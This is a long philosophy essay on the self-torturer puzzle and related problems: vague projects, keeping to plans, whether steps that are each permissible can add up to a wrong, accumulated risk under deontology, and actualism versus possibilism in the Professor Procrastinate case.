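Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from the idea that most of our aims are vague. To write a book, you have to work on it many times, but no particular afternoon is essential. Suppose you put down the newspaper one Sunday and went back to your desk, though you could have read another article and still finished the book. That doesn't show that going back to work was irrational, because if you had kept reading every time one more article would make no difference, you would never have finished.

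Tenenbaum and Raffman call an aim of this sort a vague project. Someone with a vague project must do enough of the necessary work over the whole period, and may work on it even at moments when something else would serve them slightly better. Someone who never gets round to writing the book has acted irrationally, even if no single decision to put it off was irrational. They call this top-down irrationality.

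They think the self-torturer has two vague projects, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. He may refuse the money at some point for the sake of the second project, and if he never does, he has failed at it. This would explain why his knowledge of the series matters. They imagine an amnesiac who forgets each turn, blames his pain on an old injury and never expects another offer. The amnesiac could also end up in agony, but he doesn't seem irrational, because as far as he knows, he only ever makes one choice.

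Chappell objects that nobody sensible cares about avoiding pain in this way. Suppose it takes 20 turns before it becomes unclear whether a life is still "relatively free of pain", and 5 more before it clearly isn't. Someone who cared mainly about keeping such a life might rather go from 0 to 19 than from 19 to 25, even though the first change adds three times as much pain. In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), Chappell makes a similar point about writing a book, and finds it strange to aim for some vague level of adequacy. The objection seems right about pain, which matters whether or not a life still counts as "relatively free" of it, but is less convincing about books, since an author may just want to finish a decent one.

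But even a project with a real end point may not need a new theory of rationality. Elson borrows an example from Richard Tuck about a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. One stone never seems to make the difference between a cairn and a few loose stones, so he keeps putting off the work. In Elson's more precise version, the shepherd needs 15 stones, each takes half an hour to move, and he has ten hours. He can watch television for two and a half hours, but then he must start. If nobody can say exactly how many stones make a cairn, the latest safe time to start is unclear, but that doesn't mean he can always wait a little longer.

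White objects, more seriously, that Tenenbaum and Raffman don't say when the permission applies. Suppose a nuclear plant near your office is leaking radiation while you are writing an article. Staying at your desk is the sort of thing you do to get an article written. But you could write just as well at home, and staying will probably shorten your life, so you should obviously leave. One natural explanation is that you shouldn't give up a substantial gain in one project for something that makes no appreciable difference to any other. That explanation, however, implies that the self-torturer should take the $10,000 every time. Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that the permission has limits, but they need one that requires you to leave the office without also requiring the self-torturer to go to setting 1,000.

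### Keeping to a plan

Quinn's more practical solution was that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point at the beginning and keep to it unless he learns something unexpected. He can choose one even if he finds it hard to compare settings that are close together. White describes a method proposed by Erik Carlson, in which the self-torturer considers only widely spaced settings, such as 0, 50 and 100. If 300 is clearly better than all the lower settings on this list, and 350 is clearly worse than at least one of them, he should plan to stop at 300.

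When he gets to 300, he will prefer 301. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that he should still stop, because if he abandons his plan he can expect to continue all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman question that expectation. Someone who planned to stop at 25 might go on to 26 and stop there, with more money and no noticeable increase in pain, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational.

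Portmore tries to explain why someone should stop without denying that the next setting is better. Quintin has sensibly resolved to stop at setting 50, knowing that 51 will tempt him. He could reach 51 by accidentally knocking the dial, but he can't choose to have an accident. To advance by choice, he would have to reconsider his resolution because of the temptation it was meant to resist. Portmore thinks this would be a bad response to Quintin's reasons, and that nobody ought to do what they can do only by responding badly to their reasons. So it isn't true that Quintin ought to advance, even though he would be better off at 51.

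This implies that if Quintin could take a pill that would make him advance to 51 and stop there, he should take it. Portmore accepts this, though it is strange that Quintin should arrange to be at 51 but shouldn't simply turn the dial. One could also doubt the principle about resolutions, since Portmore defends it mainly by saying that it is intuitive.

White has a simpler objection to any solution that depends on a plan the man has actually made. Suppose he never makes one. He assumes he will stop before things get too bad, takes the money every week and ends up at 1,000. He hasn't broken a resolution, but he has plainly gone wrong. Another man who also made no plan but happened to stop at a sensible setting would have avoided the main mistake, so that mistake isn't the failure to plan, though we might criticise that too.

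White therefore suggests that the self-torturer may turn the dial to the next setting only if that turn could have been part of a plan that would have been rational to adopt at the beginning, whether or not he actually made one. If it would have been foolish to plan on going beyond 300, he shouldn't go beyond 300. This rule still allows Barry to accept a single injection. Someone whose only options are 799 and 800 can reasonably choose 800, even though someone who could have stopped at 300 can't reasonably plan to go that far.

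The usual objection to this reasoning is that it is backward-looking. At setting 300 the man can no longer return to 0, so how 301 compares with 0 seems irrelevant. White replies that he is responsible for more than the latest turn. If he advances from 399 to 400, he has also taken himself from 0 to 400, and we can ask him to defend the whole move. He knew from the start that some ways of continuing would be disastrous, so he can't treat each week's choice as if it were unconnected to the earlier ones.

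White's rule is less helpful to someone who has already gone too far. At setting 998, there may be no sensible answer to whether it would have been more foolish to plan to stop there or at 999. White accepts that the man's original options may no longer be relevant by then, though the man might still ask what it would have been reasonable to plan at some later date. For anyone who hasn't yet passed the sensible settings, White's rule seems the best of these proposals. With it, the man can decide when to stop without relying on a resolution he may never have made, and he can use Elson's calculation where the numbers are available.

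### What the self-torturer is doing

White's reply depends on how we describe the man's act. Chrisoula Andreou had already explored a similar idea in *The Good, the Bad, and the Trivial* (2014), which discusses people who gradually bring about something they dread, such as terrible health, through a long series of acts with trivial effects. We seem forced to call each act permissible even though the series foreseeably leads to an unacceptable and avoidable result.

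She argues that this overlooks how much a person can be doing at one moment. Someone who cracks an egg may also be baking a cake, although the cake won't exist for another hour. Similarly, someone who lights a cigarette may be ruining his health. Although this cigarette has a trivial effect, ruining his health is a serious thing to be doing, and serious damage is bound to follow if he carries on to the end. An accurate description of what he is doing now can therefore connect it to the damage.

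This gives Andreou a way to resist top-down irrationality. Super (2023), in *Instrumental Rationality in Temporally and Collectively Extended Action*, contrasts her view with Tenenbaum's later work, using the example of someone who eats too many treats. Tenenbaum holds that this person can be rational each time they eat a treat and still be irrational over time. Andreou is sceptical, since what the person is doing at a particular moment may include an activity that continues beyond it.

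Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences* that Andreou, in the book *Choosing Well*, thinks disorderly preferences can be rational, but that rational people don't always act on them. On this view, the self-torturer may go on preferring each setting to the one below it, as long as he refuses one in time.

It is hard to know when the more serious description is true. Suppose two men have both turned the dial ten times. One will stop there and enjoy his $100,000, while the other will continue into agony. We can say the second man is torturing himself, but at setting 10 he has done exactly what the first has, and he doesn't intend to end up in agony either. If his later turns make the description true, he may not be able to tell at setting 10 whether it applies to him. Whether later steps can affect an earlier one in this way is a larger question. Andreou's account is most convincing when someone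 is already well into a pattern and shows no sign of stopping.

Andreou extended her solution to groups, such as people who together damage the environment. In the 2024 article, Super argues that the solution may work for one person but has only limited application to groups, because the two kinds of case differ fundamentally in what can be attributed to the individual. The self-torturer made the earlier turns of the dial and can make the later ones, so it is natural to say that he is taking himself from 0 to 1,000. If a driver's trip is one of a billion, it may be true that we are damaging the climate, but it doesn't follow that she is. We would first need some reason to attribute the group's activity to her, which is close to what Parfit and his critics were arguing about.

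### When someone else feels the pain

Now suppose that one man turns the dial and gets the money, while another feels the current. This is the Bad Old Days case, except that the torturer is paid. His preferences need not be circular, since he might prefer more money at every setting. But preferences based on concern for others can be circular. Portmore imagines an official deciding how many citizens to order to cut their carbon emissions. She would always rather give the order to one person fewer, because one person's emissions hardly matter, but she would rather give it to everyone than to no one.

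Some of the advice to the self-torturer no longer makes sense when the pain is someone else's. The self-torturer wanted a good balance between pain and money, and setting 300 might have been worth it to him. The torturer's $3 million does nothing for his victim, so it can't justify leaving the victim at setting 300. White's comparison with the starting point still works, but because the victim gets nothing in return for the pain, a plan that leaves him noticeably worse off than he was at 0 is unacceptable.

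Even if the victim received the money, asking for his agreement every week wouldn't be enough. Someone with the self-torturer's preferences would agree to every turn and end up in a state he would give up his whole fortune to escape. A doctor who operated the dial for him and could foresee this couldn't defend the result just by producing his signed consent to each turn.

A plan also binds differently when it is a promise to someone else. If the self-torturer merely resolves to stop at 25, he can let himself off when he goes on to 26, but if he has promised another person, only that person can release him.

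White uses a more ordinary promise to show that past choices can matter morally. You have promised to buy milk on your way home, though it isn't urgent. If the nearest shop happened to close early, you wouldn't have to go out of your way to find another. But if it closed while you were having a beer with friends, you would have to walk to the late-night shop, because you are responsible for the inconvenience. This is so even though the walk is equally inconvenient in both cases and there was nothing wrong with having the beer. It would have been fine to plan to go to the pub and then to the late-night shop, but not to go to the pub and then home without the milk. We would miss what is wrong with going home if we looked only at the choice you face after the pub.

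Tenenbaum and Raffman's permissions are harder to apply to the torturer. The self-torturer needed permission to refuse the money because he was balancing two aims of his own. The torturer is harming someone else, so permission to stop is not enough. Tenenbaum and Raffman also hold that a series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Extending this idea to wrongdoing would mean telling the victim that the torturer's day was wrong but that no single turn of the switch was.

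## Can steps that are each permissible add up to a wrong course of action?

The torturer of the Bad Old Days does something terrible over a day, so it is natural to assume that at least one of his thousand turns is wrong. That assumption relies on an inference philosophers call agglomeration: if each of several acts is permissible, then doing all of them is permissible. If agglomeration is valid, every wrong course of action contains a wrong step, however hard it is to find. Otherwise, the torturer's day as a whole could be wrong even if each turn was permissible.

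The simple inference from the permissibility of each step to the permissibility of the whole course of action fails in ordinary cases. It is usually permissible to drink alcohol and usually permissible to drive home, but not to drink and then drive. Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, mentions cases in which neither of two harmless acts would break a promise but doing both would. Suppose there are two slices of cake in the fridge, and you have promised to save one for your brother. You may eat either slice, but not both.

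### Describing an act with its circumstances

Portmore took the failure of agglomeration to show that a moral theory must judge sequences of acts as well as single acts. Chappell, in *Ethics without Act-Sequences* (2009), replied that "driving home" is only a type of act, and that whether an act of this type is permissible depends on the circumstances. The drinker actually drives home drunk, which is wrong by itself. Chappell expected that any series that seems wrong will include at least one act that is wrong when fully described, including what the person has already done. Chappell did not see what it would add to say that the sequence of drinking and then driving is wrong as well.

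This works well for drunk driving, because the alcohol makes the drive more dangerous. It also works for the cake, because once you have eaten one slice, eating the other leaves your brother with nothing. Eating the second slice is therefore wrong, whichever slice it is. Chappell gives a similar example about a duty to donate to charity either at the office or at home. Someone who gave nothing at the office acts wrongly by giving nothing at home, although that would have been fine if they had donated at the office.

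A vague promise is harder to deal with. Suppose you promised to go easy on your brother's wine while he was abroad. You drank a bottle a week, and by the time he came home you had clearly broken your word, but no particular bottle seems to have broken it. Describing one of them as the ninth bottle since he left doesn't help much. Similarly, describing a turn of the torturer's switch as the turn from setting 499 to setting 500 doesn't explain what is wrong with it unless the victim is worse off at 500. Chappell believes some turns make him worse off, but anyone who denies this can't use the reply.

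### One act or many?

The drinker and the cake eater show only that agglomeration needs a condition. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, proposed a more careful version called Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If each of two acts is permissible whether or not you do the other, then doing both is permissible.

In Huemer's example, Susan can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but it will explode if she cuts both. She may cut the red wire only if she leaves the blue one alone, so the principle doesn't imply that she may cut both. For the same reason, it doesn't permit drunk driving or eating the second slice.

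Huemer's *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (2009) defends another principle, that whether behaviour is permissible can't depend on whether it counts as one action or several. Huemer compares this to an argument of Galileo's. Aristotle thought heavy objects fall faster than light ones, and Galileo asked what would happen if someone tied a light musket ball to a heavy cannonball. If we count them as one object, that object is heavier than the cannonball and should fall faster. If we count them as two, the musket ball should slow the cannonball down. But how fast things fall can't depend on how we count them, and Huemer thinks the same is true of right and wrong.

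Under this principle, the torturer can't admit that turning the dial straight from 0 to 1,000 would be torture and then defend himself by saying that he performed a thousand separate acts instead. But the principle doesn't show that any of those acts was wrong, because someone could consistently hold that the whole day was wrong and that every turn was permissible, whether we count the day as one act or a thousand. To show that at least one turn was wrong, we also need something like Two Rights.

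### Two wrong acts that help everyone

Huemer used the principle about counting to argue against "weak deontology", the modest view that some ways of harming a person are wrong even if they give somebody else a larger benefit of a similar kind. Nearly every deontologist accepts at least this much. Weak deontology leaves open that a vastly larger benefit might justify the harm.

Mary works in a prison where two prisoners, A and B, are being unjustly tortured with electric current. She can't stop it, but she can turn two dials. The first dial increases A's current and reduces B's by twice as much, and the second does the same with A and B swapped. In the table, a positive number means less pain.

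| | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| First dial | −1 | +2 |
| Second dial | +2 | −1 |
| Both dials | +1 | +1 |

Suppose both prisoners start at pain level 3. The first dial moves A to 4 and B to 1, and the second then brings both to 2.

Weak deontology seems to forbid Mary to turn the first dial, because that would hurt A to help B. It also seems to forbid turning the second, even after she has turned the first, because B doesn't deserve any of the added pain. Huemer then appeals to a companion principle that if it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do another given that you do the first, it is wrong to do both. Mary should therefore leave both dials alone. But turning both would help both prisoners, and hardly anyone would object if a single dial reduced each man's pain by one level.

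Huemer concluded that consequentialism is the only natural solution, because it permits both turns. He nevertheless favours weak deontology, according to *The biggest problem with deontology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

In Mary's case, each turn looks wrong although turning both dials is permissible. The torturer's case is the reverse, since each of his turns looks permissible although the whole day is wrong. Someone who thinks that a course of action can be right or wrong independently of its steps can accept both judgments. Anyone who rejects that idea has to explain both cases another way.

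A deontologist might say that A would consent to the first turn provided Mary also makes the second. Huemer answers that A might be too indignant to consent to any extra pain, since he deserves no pain at all. If a mugger is going to punch or shoot you, you may prefer the punch, but you don't consent to it. Huemer added in a later exchange, in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club*, that nobody needs a prisoner's consent to reduce his torture. Mary would therefore need consent for each turn by itself but not for the two together, so the puzzle remains.

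A better reply is that we should judge Mary's treatment of each prisoner by everything she does to him as part of one plan. B can't complain much about the second dial if the plan that includes it leaves him in less pain than before. Another of Huemer's examples, which the Forum post quotes, supports this. One computer program steals a dollar from B's bank account and gives A two dollars, one of which comes from you. Another program does the same with A and B reversed. Running only one would be theft, but running both leaves each person a dollar richer, and it would be odd to say you had committed two thefts.

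Huemer thinks this kind of exemption is ad hoc. He imagines that Mary turns only the first dial and then leaves her job. Ten years later, she meets the same two prisoners in another prison and turns only the second dial. Deontologists would presumably say that she acted wrongly both times, and Huemer asks why it should matter if the gap were one second instead of ten years. A deontologist can answer that the difference lies in Mary's plan, not in the length of the gap. The Mary who changes jobs never has a plan that helps both men. She hurts one prisoner to help the other, and later does the reverse.

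But suppose that Mary finds the first dial already turned and can't remember whether she or another guard turned it. If her plan matters, she has to find out before she touches the second dial, even though the prisoners are in the same position either way. Huemer finds this very implausible, and it is a real problem for the reply. The reply also makes it matter whether two turns belong to a single plan, which fits badly with his principle about counting. Deontologists may still prefer to accept these problems, since otherwise they would have to say either that Mary must leave both men in more pain or that she may hurt one of them just to help the other.

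### Risks that build up

Two Rights also conflicts with a common way of thinking about risk. Suppose a moral rule allows acts with up to a 1 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, provided they do enough good, and forbids anything riskier regardless of the benefits. If someone performs n independent acts, each with risk p, the chance of at least one death is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of acts | Risk of each act | Chance of at least one death |
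|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 1.79% |
| 200 | 0.5% | about 63% |

The rule allows each act. But if we treat two acts that each carry a 0.9 per cent risk as a single course of action, their combined risk is above the limit. Describing the acts more fully helped with drunk driving, but it doesn't help here, because the first act doesn't make the second any more dangerous.

Huemer used this problem against absolutists, who think that some kinds of act are wrong no matter how much good they would do. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he didn't commit. Since courts can never be completely certain that a defendant is guilty, an absolutist needs to say how much risk they may take. Huemer considered three answers:

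1. **No risk at all.** Courts could never punish anyone. Similar rules about other wrongs would forbid almost everything we do, because nearly every act has some chance of being wrong in the relevant way.
2. **Any risk short of certainty, if the benefits are large enough.** The absolute prohibition would then hardly ever apply, because we are almost never certain of anything.
3. **Any risk below a certain limit, if the benefits are large enough.** This is more plausible, but it leads to cases in which you may do each of two things regardless of whether you do the other, but may not do both.

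An absolutist who chooses the third answer could apply the limit to the total risk a person takes. Someone who has already taken a 0.9 per cent risk would have only about 0.1 per cent left, so taking another 0.9 per cent risk would be wrong. On this view, Chappell would be right that the series contains a wrong act.

Huemer objects that a defendant's fate would then depend on what the jurors had done before. One jury might need to be 95 per cent sure of guilt, while another would need to be 99 per cent sure because it had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. If we also counted the risks taken by other juries, the required standard of proof would soon approach certainty. Even a very cautious court system would eventually reach the limit on total risk. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, and courts convict only defendants whose chance of being innocent is a thousandth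 of that, or 1 in 100,000. Among a million such convictions, about ten would probably be mistaken.

A further problem with budgets is that a past risk may already be over. Before either act takes place, the chance of a death is 1.79 per cent. If the first act then harms nobody, the chance that the second will kill someone is 0.9 per cent, the same as if the first had never happened. It is hard to see why the first act, having harmed nobody, should make the second one worse.

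### Do risks to different people add up?

Perhaps we shouldn't add up risks to different people. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, argue that moral constraints protect individuals, not collections of individuals. If 200 acts each put a different person at a 0.5 per cent risk, no single person has a complaint about the 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will be harmed. Someone endangered by all 200 acts would have a complaint. This would explain why a society can run courts even though they are sure to convict some innocent people.

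But the proposal permits some acts that are clearly wrong. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, imagines that driving to the shop for running shoes will make your car release a virus that moves rapidly around the world until it finds and kills the one person who isn't immune. The drive is almost certain to kill somebody, but each person's chance of being the victim is only about 1 in 7 billion. If it is permissible to impose a risk that small on one person to get new shoes, and risks to different people don't add up, then the drive is permissible, which Tenenbaum thinks is obviously false.

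Tenenbaum offers a different reply to Huemer. He accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act in it is permissible. Suppose you bring your dog to work, knowing that one of your colleagues is allergic to dogs but not which one. They will have a serious reaction only if they are stuck in a lift with the dog for a long time. This is extremely unlikely, so Tenenbaum assumes that you may take the dog up to your office. Then you become the lift operator, and the dog rides up and down with you all day. Each ride is as safe as before, but the total risk to your colleague is now significant. Tenenbaum thinks you may bring the dog on any particular day, but not every day.

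He supports this by imagining that your colleague becomes ill. If you had brought the dog only occasionally, you could honestly apologise for a tragic coincidence, but if you had brought it every day, your colleague could reply that this was bound to happen sooner or later. Once you know you will bring the dog every day, you can't choose to consider each ride separately. You could still make an exception now and then, just as someone who thinks cycling to work every day is too dangerous could reasonably cycle to an occasional concert.

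In Tenenbaum's view, setting up a court system is a different kind of act from holding a trial, so a different rule may apply to it. In other cases, dividing a risk into many acts makes no important difference. Firing six revolvers at Mary, each with one bullet in its six chambers, is no better than firing one revolver with four bullets in it, since she has about a 67 per cent chance of being shot either way. The same would be true of firing 220 guns, each with one bullet in its 200 chambers, although each shot has only a 0.5 per cent chance of hitting her.

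The guns example doesn't show that permissible acts can add up to a wrong one, because even one shot at Mary would be wrong without a very good reason. The dog example is better, and difficult for Chappell. The later rides are no more dangerous than the earlier ones, so describing them more fully doesn't reveal which of them is wrong. Chappell could reuse the argument about the self-torturer's turns, that if they are all alike and not worth taking together, none is worth taking. By this expected-value reasoning, you shouldn't have brought the dog to work even once.

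### Prohibitions with more flexible rules

Tenenbaum's view isn't the only option for someone who believes in absolute prohibitions. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, studies the problem mathematically and finds that Huemer's criticism applies to some absolutist theories but not to others. It applies to theories that judge a risky act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, without comparing it with the alternatives. No theory of this kind can meet all four of these conditions:

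- It always says whether an act is permissible.
- It permits some acts that might violate a prohibition.
- It forbids some acts that aren't certain to violate one.
- It gives the same verdict on morally equivalent acts in morally equivalent situations.

If such a theory allows small risks but forbids large ones, enough small risks will add up to a large one. The theory then permits each act described separately but forbids the same acts described together.

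Lee-Stronach identifies two rules that avoid the problem. Under one, you choose the option that best avoids wronging people and consider other benefits only to break a tie. It permits some risk, since even the safest option usually involves a little. But it is extremely strict, because you would have to stay at home whenever driving was even slightly riskier for other people, however much good the trip would do.

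The other rule puts an upper limit on how much benefits can count when they compete with a prohibition. Suppose killing someone counts as −100, and lesser benefits can never add up to more than 90. An act that is certain to kill is then never justified. A 0.5 per cent risk of killing counts as only −0.5, so a benefit worth 0.6 could justify it. But 200 such risks count as −100, and their combined benefits can't exceed 90, so the whole series isn't justified. As the benefits approach their limit, each new one adds less, and at some point the next risk is no longer worth taking.

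This rule would help us find a wrong step, but it is odd that a benefit should count for less because other people have already received similar ones. Lee-Stronach answers that the value of doing good can depend on not wronging anyone. That seems right when someone tortures a child to make other people happy. It is less obvious why the two-hundredth person to benefit from a small risk should matter less than the first.

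### A billion antidotes

Repeated risks also cause trouble for people who aren't absolutists. In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) found a conflict between two beliefs that many of us hold. One is that we shouldn't cure any number of headaches instead of saving someone's life. The other is that we may expose a person to a negligible risk of death for that person's own small benefit. For example, you may drive a friend to the airport to spare her a subway ride.

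Dougherty imagines someone who has swallowed poison, which will cause a headache and then death. You can bring one of two antidotes. The reliable one is certain to save the victim's life but won't help with the headache. The chancy one will almost certainly cure both, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it does nothing. His argument, slightly shortened, goes like this:

1. You may give the chancy antidote to one victim.
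2. If you may give it to one, you may give it to any number of victims in the same situation, one after another.
3. So you may give it to an extremely large number of victims.
4. If the number is large enough, it is almost certain that about one victim in every billion will die and the rest will have their headaches cured.
5. If it is wrong to bring about a certain pattern of benefits and deaths, it is also wrong to make that pattern almost certain.
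6. So you may cure 999,999,999 headaches instead of saving one life.

The conclusion contradicts the belief that no number of headaches outweighs a life. Dougherty doesn't say which of the two beliefs we should give up. The fourth step requires a very long sequence, since even with a billion victims there is only about a 63 per cent chance that anyone will die.

The second step is the easiest to question. One could say that it is fine to take the risk once or twice but not a billion times. Dougherty thinks this is a mistake, like the one people make when they leave home, wonder whether the gas is on, and decide that they needn't go back just this once, though it would be wrong never to check. Whether you should go back on Tuesday depends only on that day's risk and inconvenience, not on what you did last week. If the risk and inconvenience are the same every day, and never checking isn't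 worth the total risk, then failing to check on Tuesday isn't worth that day's risk either.

He therefore proposes that if a risky act affects only one person, whether it is permissible depends only on its possible or actual effects on that person. He makes an exception for risks that affect one another. If every extra child in a small lifeboat doubles the chance that the boat will sink, the number of children already on board matters. But giving the antidote to one victim doesn't change the risk to the next.

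### Permission for each or permission for all

Kirkpatrick replied that Dougherty's argument depends on an ambiguity. The second step can be read in two ways, which are easy to tell apart in symbols. Let P mean "it is permissible that", and let A₁ mean that you give the chancy antidote to the first victim, A₂ that you give it to the second, and so on.

- **You may do each:** for any victim i, if P(Aᵢ), then P(A₁) and P(A₂) and … and P(Aₙ).
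- **You may do all:** for any victim i, if P(Aᵢ), then P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ).

The first reading gives you a separate permission for each victim. This is plausible because the victims are all in the same situation, but it doesn't imply that you may treat all of them this way. The second reading does imply this, and Dougherty needs it for the rest of his argument. But getting from the first reading to the second requires agglomeration, the inference that already failed for the two slices of cake.

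Kirkpatrick also points out that repeating an act can greatly increase the overall risk. If firing a gun at someone has a 1 in 4 chance of causing serious harm, firing it at two people has a 7 in 16 chance of harming at least one of them. Dougherty's principle about effects doesn't resolve the difference between the two readings, because it applies only to acts that affect one person, while the whole series affects billions of people.

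This is a good objection to the argument as Dougherty states it, but it doesn't remove the puzzle. Whether you may eat one slice of cake obviously depends on whether you have eaten the other, but whether you may treat a victim doesn't seem to depend on how many others you have treated. Someone who accepts the first reading but rejects the second therefore has to give up Two Rights as well. You could then act permissibly every day, never having a reason on that day to do otherwise, and still end up having done something wrong. Tenenbaum accepts this, but many people will find it almost as strange as Dougherty's conclusion.

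We could also ask whether it is wrong to give everyone the chancy antidote in the first place. Every victim has good reason to want it, including the one who dies, because the risk is tiny and the headache is certain. The same is not true of a man you leave to die on an island while you cure other people's headaches. Dougherty considers a principle based on this difference, that you may let someone die for the sake of many small benefits only if your act was in everyone's interest when you chose it. He doubts that people's interests before the outcome is known should matter so much. But people routinely accept small risks for their own benefit, and it seems reasonable to treat the victims as they would sensibly choose to be treated.

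The colleague with the allergy is in a different position, because they get nothing in return for the risk from your dog. You would therefore be wrong to start your job as a lift operator intending to bring the dog every day. It is harder to say what you should do if you never made such a plan, have brought the dog for a hundred days without trouble, and are thinking of bringing it once more. The risk on that day is no greater than on the first.

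## Does the wrongness of a step depend on the steps that follow it?

Earlier steps might make a later one wrong, as with your hundredth ride in the lift with the dog. Later steps might also make an earlier one wrong. Agreeing to do a job harms nobody unless you then fail to do it, and the torturer's first turn of the switch leads to agony only if he makes hundreds more. When the later steps are also up to you, it isn't obvious how much they should count against the first.

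### Professor Procrastinate

Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, imagined Professor Procrastinate, who receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person to do it and has the time. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and the book would never get a review, which is the worst outcome. Only his own choices would stop him from writing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version of the case to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978 under the name Holly Goldman.

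We can put numbers on a case like this. Let A be saying yes, B writing the review, and C putting it off forever.

| Course of action | Value |
|---|---|
| A, then B | +10 |
| A, then C | −20 |
| Not A | 0 |

If Procrastinate did A, he would in fact go on to C.

**Actualists** judge a step by what would actually happen if the agent took it, including what the agent would do afterwards. Saying yes would lead to C, so it counts as −20, while saying no counts as 0. Procrastinate therefore ought to say no, and A is wrong.

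**Possibilists** hold that he ought to take a step if it belongs to the best series of acts he could perform over the rest of his life. The best series here is A followed by B, so he ought to say yes and then write the review.

Possibilists and actualists disagree about whether Procrastinate's future failure affects what he ought to do now, though both can agree that he could write the review and will certainly put it off. Portmore draws the same contrast for the self-torturer. If the self-torturer would go to 1,000 once he started, actualists would tell him not to start, while possibilists would tell him to take the first turn because he could stop at 1.

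Nobody knows for certain what they will do later, but actualists can use expected value. If p is the chance that Procrastinate would write the review, saying yes is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. This is positive only if p is more than two-thirds. For a possibilist, his chance of failing makes no difference as long as he could write the review.

### Excuses and disasters

The standard objection to actualism is that it excuses people by their own vices. A reliable colleague with the same invitation would have a duty to accept it, and Procrastinate escapes that duty only because he is unreliable. The excuse is even worse when the person would fail on purpose. Suppose a professor would agree to comment on a student's paper only to harm the student with a false promise. It would be very odd if her bad intention freed her from a duty to help.

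Actualism can also imply that someone ought to do something terrible. Imagine a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one person today. He could kill nobody on either day, but he won't. An actualist has to say that he ought to kill someone today, because more people will die if he doesn't.

Possibilism avoids this result but recommends steps that lead to disaster. If we changed −20 to −20 million in the table above, a possibilist would still tell Procrastinate to say yes, because only the best series matters. Kahn gives a more serious example in a review of *Opting for the Best*, Portmore's 2019 book. Pat can't breathe and will die unless Sam cuts into her neck and then opens an airway. Sam believes she will be too disgusted to continue after making the cut, which would leave Pat in more agony and still dying. If Sam could finish but wouldn't, possibilism implies that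 she should make the cut.

A friend who knew Procrastinate well would surely advise him to say no. Possibilists can accept this, because they think that the best advice isn't always true. Fred Feldman gave the example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, you shouldn't tell him to turn right. But Procrastinate, unlike that child, would follow his friend's advice, and things would go better because he did. He can also ask himself what to do, and in that case he isn't trying to trick anyone.

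Possibilists can give a better reply by distinguishing unconditional from conditional obligations. Procrastinate ought to say yes and write the review, but given that he won't write it, he ought to say no. This seems a fair description of his position, but it leaves open which obligation he should act on when the invitation arrives.

Christopher Woodard argued that we take our future failings into account when only our own interests are involved. Someone afraid of flying is deciding whether to buy a plane ticket. The trip would do her good, and she could board the plane, but she wouldn't board it if she bought the ticket. Buying it therefore looks like a waste of money. If that is right, possibilists need to either explain why morality should be different or say that she should buy the ticket.

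They also have trouble with vice. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Apathetic Andy, who could give his spare money to charity tomorrow whatever he does tonight, but will do so only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. If he plays video games instead, he will spend the money on more games. Possibilism permits him to play, since he could play tonight and still give tomorrow, but an actualist would tell him to read.

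Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they thought what Procrastinate ought to do depends on which options we compare. If we compare saying yes with saying no, he ought to say no. If we compare complete courses of action, he ought to say yes and write the review. He can't do both, which is awkward because Jackson and Pargetter also held that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything they ought to do.

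Their ingenious answer was that if Procrastinate did say yes and write the review, it would no longer be true that he would put it off after saying yes. He would then have had no duty to say no, and he would have done everything he ought to do.

Chappell objects in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) that this works only if there is a definite fact about what Procrastinate would do. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that he would write the review. Saying yes then has an expected value of −18.5, so he would break his duty to say no even if he went on to write the review. Chappell concludes that Procrastinate simply ought to say no. Saying yes and then writing may be the best sequence, but Chappell thinks that there are reasons only for acts, and that nobody performs a sequence in the way they perform an act.

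What someone ought to do can also depend, oddly, on which options we compare. Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and that he would kill if he didn't gamble. If we compare gambling with not gambling, he ought to gamble, even though he could just go to work. In *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Chappell treats cases like this as a matter of wording, because everyone agrees that gambling is better than what he would otherwise do and that he ought to do something else. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the case of Procrastinate, where people disagree about what he should actually do.

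### Judging the whole course of action first

Smith noticed that actualism has a further problem when two acts happen at the same time. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Changing lanes there is illegal and would disrupt the traffic. From best to worst, her options are:

1. Stay in lane and don't accelerate.
2. Change lanes and accelerate.
3. Change lanes and don't accelerate.
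4. Stay in lane and accelerate, which means hitting the truck.

Jones is about to change lanes without accelerating. Since she is going to change lanes, it seems that she should accelerate, but since she isn't going to accelerate, it also seems that she should stay in her lane. If she did both, she would hit the truck. It is a mistake to treat one of these choices as fixed while we assess the other, because both are up to her. Smith concluded that we should assess each combination of acts Jones could perform at that moment as a single option.

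Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, defends a general view of this kind. It would be best to open a bag of cookies and eat just one, but if you opened the bag, you would eat them all and be sick. If we judge every option by its consequences, you ought to open the bag and eat one cookie, and you also ought not to open the bag. Portmore traces the contradiction to three claims, each of which looks plausible:

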